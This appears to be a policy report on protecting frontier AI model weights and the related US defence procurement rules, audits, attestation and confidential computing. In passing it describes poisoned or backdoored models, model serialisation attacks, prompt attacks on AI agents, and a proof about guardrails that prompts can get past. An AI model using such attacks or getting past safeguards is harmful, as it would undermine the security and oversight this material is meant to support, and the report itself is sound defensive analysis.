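The network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so the model cannot search the web and the developer does not see the requests or answers. This protects the secrets, but the developer's monitoring does not work, so someone with access to the network has to notice if an employee misuses the model or the model starts to behave strangely.

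Cross-domain solutions, which control the movement of data between networks of different classification, must meet requirements that the NSA's director sets through CNSS. Model weights are difficult to screen because a terabyte of learned numbers is much harder to inspect for hidden content than a document.

Only people with clearances may work on the system, so the developer's best engineer may not be allowed to examine a fault. Background investigations can take months, so a developer that wants to support secret networks needs cleared engineers before a fault occurs.

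Updates also reach secret networks late. A developer can send a fix to commercial customers within hours, but an agency has to bring the new version onto the secret network, test it and add the results to the file. Staff with clearances may therefore have worse models than the public, with flaws that the developer has already fixed elsewhere. President Trump told agencies to change their procurement to close this gap. Faster approval would help but leave less time to check whether a model has been poisoned.

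The developer also loses control over the model. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense for security, because a foreign hacker might be able to use any remote off-switch that a developer can. But the developer needs approval even for an urgent fix, and cannot enforce its own limits on how people use the model.

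The rule grew out of a dispute over such limits, Nguyen and Horowitz explain. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

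Running a model on an isolated network removes most of the developer's influence over it after delivery. Anything the developer built into the model during training remains, and the scans in the approval process are poorly suited to finding it.

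## How do security requirements reach defence contractors?

Most defence contractors do much of their work on their own unclassified computers, which no authorising official has to approve. The government sets security rules for those computers through its contracts. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Department of Defense (DoD) to set security rules for AI in the same way, in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. A year later there is no public sign of the new requirements, and DoD has suspended most of the independent inspections that would have helped enforce them.

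### How buying makes guidance binding

NIST cannot order a private company to follow SP 800-53, but a federal agency can refuse to buy from companies that don't. The best-known precedent is in cloud computing, where the White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011. Congress later wrote it into law. Only cloud providers that want federal customers need to go through FedRAMP. They typically implement a set of SP 800-53 controls, pay an independent assessor to test them, and apply for authorisation. Agencies can then reuse the results instead of each testing the service again.

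DoD similarly adds clauses to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, and a company that wants the contract has to accept them. Since 2017, contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, have had to follow NIST's SP 800-171. For years DoD mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, DoD's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten violated NIST's standards.

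DoD responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mainly checks whether contractors meet existing security requirements and adds few of its own. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for contractors that hold only routine contract information. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 for those that hold CUI. Level 3 adds stricter controls and a government-led assessment for important programmes that sophisticated attackers are likely to target.

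DoD announced CMMC in 2019 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025, at first with self-assessments. The second phase, due a year later, would have required many Level 2 contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor, but on 13 July 2026 DoD suspended it and began reviewing the whole programme.

### What does Section 1513 cover?

CMMC protects information that the government supplies or that a contractor produces for the government. It usually doesn't cover the weights of a commercial model, because the developer trained the model for its own business. A contractor could therefore pass a CMMC assessment and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server, as long as that server held no government information.

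Congress closed this gap, at least in law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) covers any AI system that DoD acquires and all the components involved in developing and running it. Congress listed source code, model weights, training and other development data, details of methods and algorithms, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. The details of methods and algorithms include the insights that RAND considers harder to protect than weights. Accelerators and buildings are not on the list, but the list gives only examples, and DoD's framework must include physical security.

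The framework has to address these risks:

- insiders and poorly trained staff in DoD's own workforce
- counterfeit parts and poisoned data from suppliers
- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data.

It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and DoD has to evaluate the monitoring products already on the market.

Congress wanted protection to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. For the most capable models, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". This would be much stricter than CMMC Level 2, because the rules for national security systems are designed to counter more capable attackers. Congress did not define "most capable" or adopt RAND's security levels, so DoD has to decide which models need this protection.

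DoD must build its security framework on NIST's publications and CMMC as far as feasible. It must then amend DFARS "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework. The rules must differ for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI, so a host should not have to meet a requirement that only makes sense for a developer.

#### Costs, benefits and consultation

Before imposing requirements, DoD has to consider their costs and benefits, including how much they would slow AI development and deployment. It also has to make the trade-offs transparent where feasible. This will be difficult for the strictest measures, such as those in the SL5 draft, which has no estimate of how much they would hinder research.

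Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that DoD will favour speed, citing a memo of 9 January in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Lawfare is more optimistic about security, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. Hegseth may well want secure AI and still refuse to wait for it, so neither the memo nor the definition shows how DoD would treat a security requirement that would cause delays.

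Congress also told DoD to seek help from industry and academia through a public-private partnership, but it did not require public comment on the framework itself. A change to DFARS normally goes through a comment period, and 97 respondents commented on the CMMC contract rule, according to the Federal Register (2025). If DoD instead chose "other similar action", such as terms in individual contracts, outsiders might not get a chance to comment.

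### Two related orders, and the deadlines

Two other provisions of the act concern DoD's own use of AI, so they affect contractors less directly. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) ordered a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats such as malicious prompts, model extraction and model serialisation attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a saved model file so that it runs when an engineer loads the file. DoD also had to review its current practices and report any gaps to Congress.

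AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by DoD's chief digital and AI officer to assess AI models. The team's standard method must cover performance, testing, documentation, ethics and security, including FedRAMP. A developer that sells to DoD may therefore have to explain in some detail how it built its model.

| What DoD has to do | Section | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
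| Set up the model assessment team | 1533 | 1 June 2026 |
| Adopt the AI security policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report on current AI security practices | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Choose lead offices for different uses of AI | 1533 | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the standard assessment method | 1533 | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems | 1533 | 1 January 2028 |
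| Finish the contractor framework and rules | 1513 | None |

The first four deadlines have passed with no public sign of the policy or either report, and no public confirmation that the team exists. DoD may have delivered the reports privately, since they were for congressional committees, but contractors cannot prepare for a policy they have not seen. DoD's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity, which predates the act, is still its most detailed public advice on the subject.

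The last row matters most to contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC grew out of the defence act for fiscal year 2020. Congress passed that act in December 2019, and CMMC entered contracts almost six years later. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031. DoD may move faster because it can reuse some of its earlier work, but Congress set no deadline.

Even the 2028 assessments will leave some systems out, because an AI system counts as major only if at least 500 people in DoD use it each year, among other conditions. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. A model that helps 40 officers plan air strikes could escape the mandatory assessment, while one that answers thousands of employees' questions about parking permits could be assessed if its failure would seriously harm operations.

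#### What would the 2027 act add?

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law on 8 December 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate committee wanted DoD to write security standards for AI agents and proposed grants to help small businesses pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

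A later text of the bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a trial of automated tools for data security in AI systems. Such tools typically look for sensitive data and check who can access it. They could, for example, help a contractor find a forgotten copy of its training data, but a trial does not require contractors to use them.

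### One contractor's obligations

Suppose a company with 60 employees runs another firm's language model on its own servers. The army sends it maintenance records, some of which are controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the company returns forecasts of which parts will fail.

#### What it must show today

The army's contract requires CMMC Level 2. During the suspension the company can assess itself, so it checks its systems against all 110 requirements and enters the result in a DoD database. According to the Department of War's CMMC page, the resulting status lasts three years, but the company has to affirm every year that it still complies. If it falls short on some requirements, it may get a conditional status and 180 days to meet them.

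Few of those requirements are specific to AI. For example, the company has to control who can log in, but nobody will ask whether it clears an accelerator's memory between jobs or can detect a poisoned model.

#### What it must pass down

The company has to pass the requirements down to any supplier that will handle the army's information. If the company stores the records with a cloud provider, that provider generally has to meet FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent.

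CMMC does not apply to the model's developer if it only delivers the weights and never sees the army's records. But if the company sends the developer a faulty answer to investigate, along with the records that caused it, the developer has received CUI and needs to protect it too.

#### What Section 1513 could add

A company that hosts an AI system under a DoD contract would come under Section 1513. If the new rules followed existing guidance, the company might have to show who can copy the model's weights, isolate the storage that holds them, and check that the weights file matches the one the developer signed.

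The rules are harder to apply to the developer, because Section 1513 covers companies that have a contract or other agreement with DoD, and in this example the developer has neither. Yet only the developer knows where the training data came from, and Congress specifically listed poisoned data as a risk. DoD could require the company hosting the model to get evidence from the developer, but a company with 60 employees has little power to demand confidential records from one of the largest AI companies. It would be more practical for DoD to assess each widely used model once and let every host rely on the result, much as agencies reuse FedRAMP assessments. The team set up under Section 1533 could do this, but Congress did not connect the team's work to the rules for hosts.

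#### What happens if it falls short

A company without the required CMMC status cannot win the contract. It could move the work to a host that complies, or give up the army as a customer. If it falsely claims to comply, the False Claims Act lets the government sue for up to three times its losses, plus penalties. This gives self-assessments some force, but only if someone discovers that a statement was false.

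### Objections from contractors, and the replies

#### Cost to small firms

DoD estimated that a first Level 2 assessment by an outside assessor would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration (SBA) puts the full cost of compliance much higher, at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself (cited in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

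The two agencies count different costs. DoD assumed that contractors already had the controls in place, because their contracts had required them since 2017. The SBA's total can include new equipment, software and staff. CSIS fairly points out that critics often confuse the cost of an inspection with the cost of security that a firm should already have paid for. By the SBA's figures, a firm that assesses itself still faces about two-thirds of the cost, so suspending outside inspections cannot remove most of it.

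The cost of compliance may still keep good suppliers out. A company bidding for its first defence contract has to pay before it knows whether it will win, while an established contractor already has a compliant network. Large contractors have made this worse by demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that have no access to CUI, in case they need it later. Grants, loans or a clearer rule on which suppliers need Level 2 would help new bidders without lowering the standard. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programmes that cover CMMC costs.

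#### Slow certification

CSIS reports that by late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that DoD had not shown this was enough. An AI assessment would need people who also understand accelerators, training data and model files, so the shortage of assessors could be worse for AI.

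DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has a more basic objection: CMMC checks security only at one point in time. In *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Harper (2026) reports that Davies wants continuous checks that keep pace with attackers. Continuous checks suit AI because a host may replace its model several times during the three years a CMMC status lasts. Davies also complained that CMMC ignores the equipment on manufacturers' production lines. AI data centres have a similar weakness in their power and cooling controls.

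The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, makes the strongest defence of outside assessments. It told DoD that there was "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification and that self-assessment had already failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the inspector general's review supports its position. Continuous monitoring could replace some inspections, provided someone other than the contractor can see the results.

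DoD received more than 1,100 responses to its questions about reform, and Davies said that over half supported the pause. The responses are weak evidence of what contractors in general think, because companies that found CMMC expensive had more reason to write. Universities also replied. EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). By late October, DoD's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

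#### Duplication

An AI host could face separate reviews under CMMC, FedRAMP, Section 1513 and the Section 1533 model assessments, all of which might cover who can log in to the same server. Congress anticipated some of this overlap and told DoD to base the new framework on existing ones and to write procedures for accepting other agencies' assessments of a model. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes a "sweeping regulatory harmonization demand" in the act. These instructions should reduce repeated paperwork if DoD follows them, but the reviews would still have different purposes. A secure server can run a poisoned model, so a CMMC result does not prove that the host's model is sound.

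### When the government sees the supplier as the risk

Governments can also use purchasing to exclude a supplier completely. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that Congress barred DoD in the 2026 act from using AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, including China and Russia, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The Pentagon applied the same idea to an American company when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

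The dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance became public in February 2026. The California ruling against one designation and the appeals court's ruling for the other can both stand because the designations rest on different laws.

The appeals judges split two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November. If the imagined host had chosen Anthropic's Claude, it might have to replace the model to keep its army contract, even if it met all 110 CMMC requirements.

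The government wants to be sure that a supplier cannot interfere with a military operation, whereas Anthropic was worried about what the military might do with a model that worked as intended. Congress did not list that second risk in Section 1513. The government's concern is reasonable, but it applies to almost any company that can update its software remotely. An isolated network and NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes would address much of it without excluding the supplier.

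Excluding Anthropic also reduces the government's influence over the company's security. Section 1513 applies only to AI that DoD acquires, and Congress told DoD to give priority to the most capable systems, which include Anthropic's. As long as the designation keeps Anthropic out of defence contracts, DoD cannot use those contracts to make the company protect its model weights, even though foreign spies would want the weights just as much.

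## How can a claim of strong security be checked?

A defence contractor that assesses itself asks the government to take its word, and an AI developer that rents servers often has to take someone's word too. Suppose a cloud provider promises that none of its staff can read the developer's model weights. The developer could ask for five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
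| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider's own statement | What the provider will say in public, at some legal risk if it lies | Anything the provider does not know or prefers to leave out |
| Document audit | Written rules exist, and the records match them | Whatever nobody recorded |
| Penetration test | Whether one team got in, with the methods and time it had | Other methods and more patient attackers |
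| Laboratory certificate | One version of one component met a published standard | How the provider installed it, and everything around it |
| Attestation | Which software a particular chip is running | Flaws in that software, and attacks on the chip itself |

### Statements, audits, tests and certificates

A company can easily make claims about its own security, but those claims are more credible when they are embarrassing. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses when it wrote in August that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. Every cloud provider, by contrast, has a commercial reason to promise that its customers' model weights are safe.

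In a document audit, an assessor compares the provider's rules with its records. If two people have to approve any copying of weights, the assessor might check 30 copies from the past year for both approvals. This can reveal that staff ignore the rule, but it can't detect copies that nobody recorded. The audit's value also depends on who decides what the assessor examines. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells security assessments, and so has an interest in demand for thorough ones.

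A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, examines the system as it actually runs. If they succeed, the claim was false. If they fail, the result is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how likely they were to find a way in if one existed. If the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a way in exists, and the testers would find it 60% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to 29%. But if the only possible way in is one that a foreign intelligence service might find after two years of work, the testers may have had a 5% chance of finding it, and their failure lowers the figure only to 49%.

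Repeating the tests helps, particularly after changes to the system. The SL5 draft requires companies to keep testing whether someone could get data out of their networks, but lets each company decide how often.

Laboratories can examine a single component much more closely than a visiting team can examine a data centre. Thiergart and colleagues require the encryption devices that link sites to be certified at Level 3 or above under FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for cryptographic equipment. Government contractors can also get devices that meet the NSA's higher Type 1 standard. Their draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against a hostile state.

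A certificate applies only to the version the laboratory tested. If the maker later fixes a flaw, the operator may have to choose between a certified device with a known flaw and a corrected one that is not yet certified. Some important components have no settled test. For example, the SL5 draft lists as an open question how to certify the software that screens incoming data for poisoned documents.

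### How attestation works

Attestation comes closest to the "receipts" in the title of Erich Devendorf's July talk for RAND, because the machine itself can produce fresh evidence whenever someone asks. In a typical arrangement, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, for example by burning microscopic fuses in a different pattern for each chip. The server around the chip cannot read the key, so the key serves as an identity that nobody else should be able to copy.
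2. When the chip starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip combines each new fingerprint with the result so far, so a program that runs later cannot erase the trace of an earlier one.
3. The developer sends the chip a random number and requests a report. The chip puts the number and its measurements into the report and signs it with a key that the hardware protects. The random number stops the provider from passing on an old report from before it tampered with the software.
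4. The developer's own computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compares the measurements with those of the software that the developer approved.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected area of that chip can open. If anything differs, the developer keeps the key, and the provider has only an encrypted file.

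The provider only carries the messages, so the developer does not have to trust the provider's staff. The accelerators in a training cluster can check one another in the same way before they exchange data.

The report identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. If the approved version has a flaw that lets an attacker read the memory, the measurements will still match. Measurements taken at start-up also reveal little about what happened afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to repeat the checks continuously and keep logs that reveal any tampering.

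The developer also has to trust the chip maker. A spy who changed the chip during manufacture could install a back door beneath all the other protections, and a spy who copied the keys could sign false reports. The basic report also doesn't show where the chip is or who has access to the room.

### What does confidential computing on accelerators protect?

Attestation shows that a protected area is running the right software, but confidential computing still has to keep everyone else out of that area while the accelerator works. In the SL5 design, the weights and data arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the server from the relevant part of its own memory before decrypting them. After the calculation, it encrypts the results before restoring the server's access. If these steps happened in the wrong order, the server could briefly read the unencrypted data.

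A large model runs on many accelerators at once, so the links between them need encryption too. With all these protections in place, even an administrator with full control of the server's software should be unable to read the weights.

Current commercial chips offer part of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues identify three gaps between what the chips do and what SL5 requires.

#### Dependence on the host processor

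An accelerator sits in a server with an ordinary processor, which loads the accelerator's programs and gives it work. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in that processor to isolate memory and check code. A developer therefore has to trust two chips, often from two makers, and a flaw in the processor can expose weights on the accelerator.

The SL5 draft does not allow this dependence, and a research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, shows one way to avoid it.

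#### Physical attacks

Chip makers' confidential-computing designs are not normally meant to stop attackers with physical access to the hardware. This is a large gap for a developer worried about the provider's own technicians. The accelerator must hold the weights unencrypted while it calculates, so its cores and memory are attractive targets.

Research published in 2025 showed that such attacks can be cheap. In October, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with access to a server attaches a device to its memory and watches the encrypted traffic. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, the team recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which let it forge attestation reports. It also extracted secret keys from software running inside a protected machine on AMD processors, and used the weakness to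 undermine the protection of Nvidia accelerators. Another team had recently described Battering RAM, which attacks an older type of memory with a device that cost about $50.

Guards, locked racks and a rule that nobody works alone would make these attacks much harder, so the gap matters less to a company with its own well-guarded data centre than to one that rents. But companies that rent need attestation most, because they cannot watch the building.

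Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover every part of the accelerator that handles unencrypted data, as well as the small component that holds the keys. The chip might erase its secrets if attacked.

#### Harmful combinations of permitted operations

An accelerator performs a long series of small operations that the host requests. Suppose one permitted operation copies numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second sends the contents of the results area to the customer. Both are necessary. But if an intruder on the host could use the first to copy the weights into the results area, the second would send them out without the accelerator running any unapproved code.

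Thiergart and colleagues propose two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could fuse many small operations into a few large ones and check that no combination of these leaks data. The second approach does not need the chip maker's help but may complicate the software. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for training, answering requests, or research on a model's inner workings, where scientists keep changing what they look at.

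### Why does a yearly audit suit AI poorly?

A computer can repeat an attestation check all day, but audits by people take weeks and often happen once a year. The CMMC status that contractors get lasts three years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

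In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supported a move away from "one and done" security. NIST's Apostol Vassilev had released his paper on the proof in December 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

#### What the proof shows

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has a policy that forbids some of them. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because anyone can keep lengthening one with harmless remarks. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The theorem states that for every checker, there is some truth about the forbidden prompts that it can never confirm.

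The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *n* is a large number. Only a finite number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program needs only some fixed code and the number *n*. If *n* is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the program takes about 10,020 bits, because 20 bits are enough to write *n*. It would therefore output a prompt that, according to the statement, no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction,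 so the checker can never confirm the statement.

#### What does not follow

Vassilev and NIST both draw the stronger conclusion that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails, but the theorem alone does not establish this. The truth that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, which a filter does not need to know to block a dangerous prompt. The argument even assumes that the search program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one. A system that answers ten approved questions and rejects everything else is a counterexample. It would be useless as a chatbot, but its rules are finite and no forbidden prompt gets past them.

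Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, and assumes there are far fewer rules than possible prompts. With a length limit, a list could in principle contain every forbidden prompt, but 26 letters and a space already allow about 10^143 different prompts of 100 characters, far too many to test.

Experience gives stronger support to the advice to keep testing. Vassilev cites 2025 work by Zou and colleagues in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails often, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack works. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. That goal is better suited to criminals than to the attackers in the SL5 draft, who might spend $1 billion.

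The result has few implications for infrastructure. Vassilev counts cloud and network protections among the guardrails but considers only attacks through prompts. Hardware limits on outgoing data and chips that run only signed code do not depend on what a prompt means, though both can fail for other reasons, such as a faulty design or a stolen signing key. The theorem also doesn't establish how often to audit a data centre.

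#### Matching the schedule to the system

Some parts of a data centre, such as shielded walls, probably change slowly enough for a yearly inspection, but the software on a busy cluster may change before the audit report is finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

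Some auditors have begun to shorten the cycle. Desai reports that AICPA, an accountants' association, and the AI assurance company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use confidential information to check frontier developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including its hardware and any models it uses only internally. An audit of public products alone would miss the unreleased model that a foreign agency most wants to steal.

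The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They differ from RAND's security levels, which describe the attackers that a system can stop. For example, a very reliable audit could show that a company has weak security.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
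| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and wider coverage of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If Brundage and colleagues are right about the top two levels, nobody can yet do an audit that rules out serious deception by the company. Better attestation could help, because an auditor could compare the chips' signed reports with what managers say. It would not help an auditor find a machine that the company never mentioned.

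Auditors need deep access, which creates a security risk because a spy who cannot get into a weight enclave may find it easier to bribe an auditor who can. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. An enclave built to the SL5 draft would add another difficulty, because the company being audited would have to test and sign any program before the auditors could run it inside.

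The proposal also includes rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, and anyone moving between the industry and an audit firm would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The government would approve this body's standards.

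Some of the authors work at organisations that test AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They could gain work if companies adopted the plan, but this does not affect whether the argument for outside audits is sound.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

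The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Most of the risks Mascellino lists concern what models might do, such as help with biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems. The list does not include theft of model weights, so an auditor might give a company a good report without examining its data centres. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, are not among the signatories.

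The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing.

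#### Who are the auditors?

Desai calls the accord encouraging but notes that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one's auditor spent months examining confidential records and the other's spent a few days reading policies.

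OpenAI has made some progress towards meeting the commitment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but finds that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Following a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman had said that independent evaluators would get the same access as employees.

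Outside evaluators can face distrust even when they are independent of the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Those ties do not make an evaluator's measurements wrong, but they could make it easier for a sceptical official to dismiss the results, which is a reason to publish methods that others can repeat.

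The companies may end up writing the missing standards themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, without government oversight. They know their own systems better than any outsider, so their help would make the standards more practical. But without the kind of government approval that Brundage and colleagues propose, the companies could be paying auditors to apply rules they wrote themselves.

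## Does coordination lead companies to adopt stronger security?

Coordination probably helps companies that already want better security. Experience in other industries suggests that many of the rest will fall short unless someone checks what they do and can penalise them.

The most useful evidence comes from a RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which compared how the United States gets private companies to protect nuclear plants, medical records, payment cards and other sensitive things. The team examined compliance regimes, which are sets of security rules together with the means of checking and enforcing them. They counted seven, though one of their lists has eight. They also reviewed earlier research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

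Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime protects best because there is so little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. They could mostly see whether companies followed the rules, and a company can follow every rule and still lose its data. Some federal officials were also reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over, and few interviewees worked at AI companies.

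### What a compliance regime needs

Mitch and colleagues found four elements that a regime needs. Where one was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

| Element | What it involves | What happened where it was weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership and capacity | A body with the authority, resources and expertise to run the regime | FedRAMP approved cloud services so slowly that some federal agencies used uncertified ones |
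| Security requirements | Detailed rules, or goals that companies can meet in their own way | The homeland-security department left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for over a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant |
| Verification | Audits, inspections, scans and reports | Some scanning tools for payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates |
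| Enforcement | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, or public disclosure | The law behind the chemical-plant programme expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it |

Companies' own statements were a poor substitute for verification. A 2019 audit found that some defence contractors lacked required controls such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The inspector general's 2022 review found much the same problem.

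Regulators seldom used their strongest penalties. They usually gave companies time to fix problems and punished only serious, repeated or wilful failures.

### Electricity and medical records

The electricity grid is the more encouraging case. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The US government recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

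Some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards, and NERC had no legal power to force them to, so it asked Congress for that power. In 2003 the grid had its largest blackout, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that let NERC penalise companies. Industry experts developed the security standards, and the federal government then approved them and made them mandatory.

This is good evidence that voluntary standards can prepare the way for binding ones, and that they did not work well enough alone. It is weaker evidence that the binding standards made the grid secure, because Mitch and colleagues give no figures for attacks or blackouts before and after 2005. A 2019 government review also found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended.

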